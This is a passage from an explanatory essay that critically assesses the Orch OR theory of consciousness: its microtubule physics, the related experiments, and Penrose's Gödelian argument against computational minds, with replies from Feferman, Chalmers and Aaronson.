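| 25 milliseconds | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 20 thousand | 800 million |
| 1 microsecond | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 500 million | 33,000 |
| 0.1 microseconds | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 billion | 3,300 |
| 0.01 microseconds (10⁻⁸ seconds) | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 50 billion | 330 |

The last row requires half of the 100 billion neurons that Hameroff and Penrose assume for the brain. They instead give a figure of 10¹⁸ dimers in a billion neurons, or one per cent of the brain. That is 20 times the number their formula requires, and it includes every dimer in those neurons. Even the number the formula requires would involve one in 20 of those dimers, 50 times the fraction they assume for the slow version. They also mention that self-energy might grow with the square of a fully coherent mass, in which case 1,600 times as much tubulin as in the slow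 version would be enough. But their counts add up the nuclei one by one, which makes the energy proportional to the number of dimers.

The review also misstates the period of a 10-megahertz oscillation as about 10⁻⁸ seconds, when it is 10⁻⁷. A state that collapses after 10⁻⁸ seconds completes only a tenth of a cycle, although Hameroff and Penrose require the collapse time to be "very much larger" than the period. Hameroff's later figure of 10⁻⁷ seconds allows one cycle. If "very much larger" is read modestly as ten cycles, the state must last a microsecond, which is more than four orders of magnitude longer than 30 picoseconds.

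A state that lasts only 10⁻⁸ seconds seems too brief to define a difference of 40 hertz between two oscillations. In that time, they drift apart by less than a millionth of a cycle, and the state's spread in frequency is about 16 megahertz, far larger than the difference. Hameroff and Penrose anticipate this problem. They propose that the state collapses into a classical oscillation at the beat frequency, rather than into one of two locations. In their proposal, the moment of collapse fixes only the phase of this oscillation, which then continues for long enough to produce the rhythm.

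That answer is consistent, but it adds a new rule to objective reduction, and Hameroff and Penrose describe it as tentative. In standard quantum mechanics, the back-and-forth between locations lasts only as long as the two energy states stay coherent. Something in the cell would also have to hold the energy difference steady to about four parts in a million of the main frequency, in warm water, for at least 25 milliseconds. For comparison, the vibration seen in albumin has a line width of about one part in 50.

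Another difficulty is that Hameroff and Penrose compare the system to many violinists playing the same note out of phase, but oscillations with random phases mostly cancel. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a 40-hertz rhythm because large numbers of neurons act in step. Something would have to synchronise the beats after collapse, and ordinary connections between neurons already produce synchronised rhythms without any contribution from microtubules.

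### Electrical resonances

Hameroff and Penrose base much of their case for coherence on experiments by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Tsukuba, Japan. They call their older prediction of a protective actin gel a "moot point" because these experiments appeared to show coherence in warm microtubules without the gel.

The group assembled microtubules from animal brain tubulin on an insulating surface and attached four electrodes to a single microtubule, two to apply alternating current and two to record. The resistance dropped sharply at particular frequencies in the kilohertz, megahertz and gigahertz ranges, including 8.9 megahertz. It was lower through a whole microtubule than through a single tubulin, and hardly depended on temperature. When Hameroff asked in 2009 whether this was quantum conductance, Bandyopadhyay answered, "Now we can only say that it's some kind of resonance."

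By 2014 Hameroff and Penrose were treating a resonance at 10 kilohertz as evidence of coherence lasting 10⁻⁴ seconds. But 10⁻⁴ seconds is the period of a 10-kilohertz oscillation. A guitar string that vibrates 100 times a second has a period of 10 milliseconds, which doesn't imply that the string stays in a quantum superposition for that long. To measure coherence, an experimenter has to prepare a superposition and show interference between its parts after a delay, or use an equivalent test of phase.

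The evidence from conductance is also hard to interpret. Hameroff and Penrose report in one place that conductance increased with the microtubule's length, which they call a sign of quantum mechanisms, but in another they describe the effect as largely independent of length. An ordinary wire conducts less well as it gets longer, and an ideal quantum wire conducts equally well at any length, so an increase would be surprising in either case. In explaining the effect, Bandyopadhyay's group emphasised the water inside the tube, whereas Hameroff attributes it to the protein wall. He accepts the group's data but rejects its interpretation.

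Mapping Ignorance objected in 2015 that nobody had reproduced the results. The later experiments with light measure something else, so they don't reproduce them either. As they stand, the recordings are evidence of unusual electrical resonances in isolated microtubules, but they involve no controllable qubit.

### Light and anaesthetics

Tryptophan, one of tubulin's ring-bearing amino acids, absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits it at a longer wavelength. In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra and colleagues used this fluorescence to measure how far the absorbed energy travels. They added different concentrations of molecules that quench the light and measured how quickly the fluorescence faded. The further the energy travels, the more likely it is to reach a quencher. They found that it spreads over about 6.6 nanometres, further than the standard theory of hopping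 between rings could explain, and that the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane shortened the distance. The University of Arizona's list of Hameroff's publications includes both Hameroff and Penrose among the paper's authors.

This is the clearest support yet for Hameroff's view that the rings form a connected path which anaesthetics can disturb. But the path is shorter than one 8-nanometre dimer, and energy can move from ring to ring without keeping its phase. The researchers also supplied the ultraviolet light themselves. The experiment shows that microtubules have an unexpected optical property, but it doesn't show whether anything in a neuron uses it.

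In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (2024), Babcock and colleagues looked for superradiance, a collective effect in which many molecules share an excitation and emit light together, faster than any of them would alone. Their calculations predicted strongly superradiant states in networks of more than 100,000 tryptophans. In the laboratory, they found that microtubules re-emit a larger fraction of absorbed light than free tubulin does, as the calculations predicted, and that the effect persisted at room temperature.

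Of all these results, this one comes closest to showing large-scale quantum behaviour in microtubules, but it is a quantum optical effect, not a qubit. The experimenters inferred the shared states from the brightness of the fluorescence and did not set, manipulate or read out individual states. Superradiance also shortens the life of an excitation, whereas a quantum memory has to last. When only one excitation is present, a set of classical antennas can speed up emission in the same way.

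Hameroff often compares microtubules with photosynthesis, where energy also moves among rings. According to Mapping Ignorance, coherence lasting less than a picosecond may be enough to help energy reach its destination in a plant but is far too short for the computation that Orch OR proposes.

Evidence from anaesthesia bears on a different part of the theory, the claim that consciousness depends on microtubules. Anaesthetic gases abolish consciousness but spare much other brain activity, so Hameroff argues that they must act at or near its source. In the 2014 review, he and Penrose gave most weight to an experiment by Emerson and colleagues, who anaesthetised tadpoles with fluorescent anthracene and traced its effect to binding in brain microtubules. Most accounts of anaesthesia instead emphasise proteins in the membranes of neurons.

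In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested the microtubule explanation in mammals. They injected male rats with either epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain, or an inactive solution. The rats then breathed 4 per cent isoflurane until they could no longer right themselves when turned over. Those given epothilone B took an average of 69 seconds longer to reach that point. The difference was large, at 1.9 standard deviations, and tolerance from repeated exposure to the gas could not account for it.

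The result suggests that microtubules contribute to isoflurane's effect, but the experiment didn't test whether they do so through quantum states. Stabilising microtubules could alter the transport of materials to synapses, or how neurons respond to the gas, through classical processes alone. Loss of the righting reflex is also an indirect measure of unconsciousness, since the reflex depends on movement as well as awareness.

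Wiest, a co-author of the rat study, draws a stronger conclusion in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported and solves the binding and epiphenomenalism problems* (2025). He combines the anaesthetic results, the optical experiments and a magnetic resonance study that reported signs of entanglement in living human brains. He argues that a collective quantum state would explain how separate sensations form one experience. But the magnetic signal came from the protons of water in the brain, which doesn't identify microtubules as the source of any entanglement, and the anaesthetic and optical results come from different preparations. Nobody has shown that a drug which changes a rat's response to isoflurane does so by changing a quantum state. Reimers and colleagues' objection to the use of Bandyopadhyay's data also applies here, because without a specified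 qubit nothing connects the observations to the theory.

*On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (2025) partly meets that demand. It proposes that dipole states of tubulin serve as the units of information and that ordered water inside the tube protects them, and it estimates a coherence time of about a microsecond. That would allow ten cycles at 10 megahertz, but on Orch OR's figures a collapse within that time would still need 500 million neurons. This calculated coherence time depends on the water behaving as a nearly lossless cavity. The paper also proposes spectroscopic tests that could reveal the predicted coupling between the water and the protein.

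## What the dispute means for Penrose's case against computational minds

McKemmish and colleagues wrote in 2009 that their result on tubulin gives hope that "digital computing could achieve truly significant levels of artificial intelligence". The inference is appealing because Penrose and Hameroff had proposed the microtubule to explain how a brain could do what no computer can, and without that explanation the brain looks more like a computer.

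Penrose begins his case against computational minds with Gödel's theorem. He then argues that the collapse of quantum states involves undiscovered physics, and only after that does he need a place in the brain where this physics could act. Microtubules are one candidate for that place. In their 2009 paper, McKemmish and colleagues challenged that candidate but not the rest of his reasoning.

### A theorem about programs that never stop

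In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose uses a version of Gödel's theorem about computations that never halt. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem never halts, because no counterexample exists. In a reply to nine critics of the book, Penrose (1996) uses the term "P-sentence" for a statement that a particular computation never halts.

Number all possible programs, and write C_q(n) for program q working on the number n. Suppose that A is a program for recognising computations that never halt: given q and n, it halts only if C_q(n) runs forever. A may miss some cases but is never wrong, which makes it sound. Now give A the same number twice. Its behaviour then depends on a single number, so it matches one of the numbered programs, say program k:

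A(n, n) = C_k(n), and therefore A(k, k) = C_k(k).

If A halted on (k, k), then C_k(k) would have to run forever. But A's run on (k, k) is the same computation as C_k(k), so C_k(k) does run forever, and A never reports it. Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow this proof and learn a truth that A can't establish.

Nobody disputes Gödel's theorem. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman found several technical errors in Penrose's account of it, but judged that correcting them would not change the rest of Penrose's case. Penrose accepted the corrections.

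Extending the argument from programs to people requires further premises. Suppose that a sound algorithm captures every method by which mathematicians could, in principle, establish P-sentences, and that mathematicians can know both what the algorithm is and that it is sound. They could then construct the P-sentence that the algorithm can't establish and see that it is true, so the algorithm would not capture all their methods. At least one of the suppositions must therefore be false. Penrose concludes that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm".

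Someone who thinks the mind is a computer can accept this conclusion because it includes the word "knowably". In a 1951 lecture that Feferman quotes, Gödel concluded only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that are absolutely unsolvable. Feferman finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but says Penrose's argument does nothing to strengthen that conviction.

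### Can mathematicians vouch for their own reasoning?

An algorithm could be sound without anyone being able to tell. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that a program that reproduces a mathematician's reasoning might be as complicated as a brain. Logicians can convert its output into a system of axioms and rules, but the rules may be as hard to understand as the program. Penrose had argued that mathematicians wouldn't rely on rules they found "fundamentally dubious". Chalmers replies that people can use a procedure reliably without being able to analyse it.

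Penrose grants that such an algorithm is logically possible but considers it far-fetched, because it would have to settle questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and such questions played no part in our ancestors' survival. He thinks natural selection instead favoured a general capacity for understanding, and that this capacity is non-computational. At a meeting in Minnesota in 2016, he put this argument ahead of the one from Gödel. In *Can computers become conscious?*, his published reply from that meeting, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered that claims that something couldn't have evolved have a poor record in biology. Penrose's argument also doesn't rule out that natural selection favoured a general capacity to learn and reason that is computational, and whether understanding is computational is the point in dispute.

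Another reply to Penrose is that human mathematicians make mistakes. Aaronson says that he judges the consistency of formal systems by trial and error. He is confident about ordinary arithmetic, fairly confident about standard set theory, and has no idea about some of its more extravagant extensions. A computer program could guess in the same way without violating Gödel's theorem. Alan Turing made much the same reply in 1950, when he argued that an intelligent machine need not be infallible.

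Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes and that they measure their work against an ideal of correct proof. He asks how purely computational beings could approach an ideal that is beyond computation. Aaronson suggests that a community of AI robots might converge on the truth about which set theories are consistent through messy experience and without guarantees, and he doubts that mathematicians converge on it in any stronger sense.

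As Aaronson remembers the discussion in Minnesota, Penrose said his argument concerned the human ability to move from a system one trusts to a stronger one that this trust already implies, and had nothing to do with mystically seeing that a system is consistent. A program can take any single such step by adding the statement that the old system is consistent. But to continue without limit, it must keep finding new ways to describe ever longer infinite sequences of steps, and Feferman agrees that no algorithm fixed in advance can do this for all of them. This limit would separate people from computers only if people could describe all the sequences, and nobody has shown that they can.

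*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that doesn't require mathematicians to analyse the algorithm. Chalmers found it more interesting than the familiar one, and both he and Penrose complained that most commentators had missed it. It goes as follows:

1. A mathematician supposes that a formal system F captures all humanly accessible methods of proof.
2. Those methods are sound, so on this supposition F is sound. So is F′, which consists of F plus the statement that F captures the methods.
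3. By Gödel's theorem, F′ has a Gödel sentence, G(F′), which is true but which F′ can't prove.
4. The mathematician has just established G(F′) using only human methods and the supposition, which is all that F′ contains.
5. F′ would therefore prove a sentence it can't prove, so the supposition is false.

Chalmers blames the contradiction on the mathematician's certainty of being sound. He adapts a result in logic to show that this certainty leads any reasoner, computer or not, to contradict itself. Let G be the sentence "this reasoner does not believe G". A reasoner that believed G would also recognise that it believed G, and so contradict itself. So a consistent reasoner doesn't believe G, which makes G true. But a reasoner certain of its own consistency can follow this proof and come to believe G, which makes it inconsistent. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound but can't know it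 with the complete certainty that Penrose requires.

Penrose replies that a reasoner can safely trust itself if it asserts only P-sentences. He imagines one that asserts every true P-sentence and no false ones, and that privately reflects on its own reliability. The problematic sentence G isn't a P-sentence for this reasoner, so the reasoner never has to assert or deny it.

The reply shows that self-trust isn't always contradictory. But this reasoner avoids the contradiction because, as Penrose says, it isn't computational. For a computer that knows its own program, "this program never outputs G" is a P-sentence, and the contradiction returns. Such a computer would have to give up its certainty that it is sound. Someone who thinks people are computers can say that people would also have to give up that certainty if they learned their own programs. Penrose finds this impossible to believe,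 because mathematicians plainly trust their methods of proof. But ordinary trust is weaker than the unassailable knowledge in his premise.

### What new physics would have to do

If the Gödelian argument succeeds, Penrose needs a physical process that no computer can simulate, and known physics doesn't seem to contain one. Aaronson defends the thesis that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate the laws of physics to any desired precision if it also has a source of random numbers. The thesis is a generalisation from the known laws rather than a theorem. Aaronson praises Penrose as almost the only AI sceptic to propose a physical property that would set the brain apart from a computer.

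Quantum computation is part of known physics, so it doesn't provide the noncomputable process that Penrose's argument requires. The state of n qubits is a list of 2ⁿ complex numbers, and each step of a quantum computation multiplies the list by a known matrix. An ordinary computer can do this arithmetic to any precision, then pick an outcome with the right probability. Fifty qubits need about 10¹⁵ numbers, and three hundred need about 10⁹⁰, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the method soon becomes impractical. A quantum computer can be vastly faster at some tasks, but it can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute with enough time and memory, and neither can decide for every program whether it halts.

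A working qubit in tubulin would support part of Orch OR without showing that the brain is non-computable. The experiments on fluorescence and anaesthetics could succeed completely and still leave Penrose's central claim unsupported. That claim also requires the collapse of the quantum state to be non-computable, and in 1996 Penrose described his reasons for expecting this as "admittedly far from conclusive".

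That conjecture concerns which of the superposed states survives, not when the collapse happens. The criterion that Hameroff and Penrose use gives only an average lifetime for the superposition. The collapse could happen at a random time and still select a state non-randomly, but the criterion doesn't imply that it does. In Diósi's closely related theory, the outcome is entirely random.

The new physics would also have to be extraordinarily powerful. Logicians study an imaginary device called an oracle, which answers questions that no program can, such as whether any given program halts. The reasoning behind Gödel's theorem also applies to a computer with an oracle, since there are truths that such a machine can't establish. Penrose accepts that a brain with this oracle still wouldn't have human understanding, and neither would one with a stronger oracle that answers questions about the first,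 and so on through an infinite hierarchy. He takes this as a sign of how mysterious understanding is. It could equally be a sign that the argument is flawed, since it now seems to exclude almost any mechanism that anyone could specify exactly. That would fit Chalmers's diagnosis that the contradiction comes from self-trust and has little to do with computers.

### Tests under a mountain

Collapse is easier to test than non-computability. In Diósi's version, gravitational collapse constantly jolts particles, and charged particles should give off faint radiation when jolted. Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, under a mountain whose rock blocks most cosmic rays. They reported finding no sign of it in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021).

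The less the mass of each nucleus is smeared out in the calculation, the more radiation the theory predicts. The experiment rules out smearing lengths below 54 picometres. The natural choice of length, the quantum spread of a nucleus in the germanium crystal, is about 5 picometres, so the version of the theory that uses it is excluded. Versions with an adjustable length are still possible if the length is set to at least 54 picometres.

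That is a problem for Orch OR if it relies on one of these versions. With a smearing length of 54 picometres, a nucleus displaced by its own width contributes about 10¹³ times less gravitational self-energy than a sharply located one. A collapse after 25 milliseconds would then require about 2 × 10²³ tubulin dimers, some 2,000 times as many as the whole brain contains by Hameroff and Penrose's figures. In *At the crossroad of the search for spontaneous radiation and the Orch OR consciousness theory* (2022), Derakhshani and colleagues judged Orch OR highly implausible when it is based on the simplest form of Diósi's model.

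Penrose's own proposal gives a collapse time without Diósi's mechanism of constant jolts and doesn't predict the radiation, so these results don't exclude it. A more direct test would put a fairly heavy object in a superposition and check whether the superposition disappears in the time Penrose predicts. Aaronson, who expects ordinary quantum mechanics to hold, mentions that the physicist Dirk Bouwmeester's group was working towards such an experiment. If the superposition did disappear as Penrose predicts, the experiment would show that gravity causes collapse, but not whether the outcome is computable.

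### What the biology can and can't refute

Critics were attacking the biology of Orch OR long before 2009. In *Gaps in Penrose's Toilings* (1995), the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland challenged both the logic and the biology. Like other critics, they cited the gout drug colchicine. Animals appear to stay conscious even when they receive it directly in the brain.

Penrose and Hameroff answered in *What 'Gaps'?*, Penrose on logic and physics, Hameroff on biology. They accused Grush and Churchland of misunderstanding the evidence about colchicine. Penrose added in 1996 that a minority of the brain's microtubules, those involved in remodelling synapses, are vulnerable to the drug, and that the treated animals did develop a kind of dementia. If most microtubules survive, the animals' wakefulness is weak evidence that consciousness doesn't depend on them. The dementia lends little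 support to Orch OR either, since damage to synapses would impair thinking on any theory. Churchland, in *Does consciousness emerge from quantum processes?*, praised the proposal's boldness but preferred to look to cognitive neuroscience for an explanation.

Penrose's reaction to the biological difficulties shows why the 2009 paper could not refute his view of the mind. He agreed with one critic that seeing how quantum coherence could survive in microtubules and spread between neurons was an extraordinary challenge, but he maintained that "somehow Nature must indeed have accomplished" it. He argues from logic that the brain must have some such mechanism, so when one fails he looks for another, as he and Hameroff did when they replaced the shape-changing qubit with dipoles and spins.

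Without a working mechanism, Penrose's position is that the brain contains a non-computable process of an unknown kind in an unknown place. This is an unsolved problem for people who find his Gödelian argument compelling. For everyone else, Orch OR was the main reason to think that a non-computable brain was physically possible, and its difficulties make it more likely that one of the argument's premises is false.

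### Intelligence without consciousness

McKemmish and colleagues expressed a hope about artificial intelligence, whereas Orch OR is a theory of consciousness. Many people who doubt that computers could be conscious accept that they could behave intelligently. Penrose goes further and holds that a computer can't even simulate the outward effects of conscious understanding, which makes his view unusually open to evidence from machines.

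The philosopher Tim Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, objected that some program could reproduce a person's outward behaviour, because everything a person says and does in a lifetime is finite. Penrose replied that the same reasoning would make it impossible to infer any physical theory from observation, since the recorded positions of the planets are finite too. He added that a program that stored an answer to every possible conversation would need exponentially more memory than the person it imitated, and that someone who already understood the questions would have to supply the answers. He expected that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a machine that lacked genuine understanding. His example was a set of chess problems, some designed to be easy for people and hard for computers and others the reverse, which had separated people from computers almost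 completely.

AI systems now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that a machine's lack of human understanding will soon show in its mathematics. But these proofs don't refute the Gödelian argument, whose conclusion is that no knowably sound algorithm could capture everything that people could in principle establish. That conclusion is compatible with an algorithm proving any particular theorem that people can prove, so no finite list of proofs can test it. The proofs also don't show whether the systems understand what they prove. Penrose could say that the systems have mathematical skill without understanding, but he would then have to explain what understanding adds to a mathematician's performance.

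Chalmers and Aaronson raise similar objections on the separate question of consciousness. Chalmers asks why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to experience any more than computation does. Aaronson says that a device that solved the halting problem would seem just as robotic as an ordinary computer, so adding one to the brain wouldn't make consciousness less mysterious. Penrose hopes that a new physical theory would differ enough from present physics for experience to fit naturally into it, though he doesn't claim that the theory alone would settle the matter.

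Aaronson also asks whether a believer in Orch OR would shoot a humanoid robot that was pleading for its life, on the grounds that it has no microtubules.
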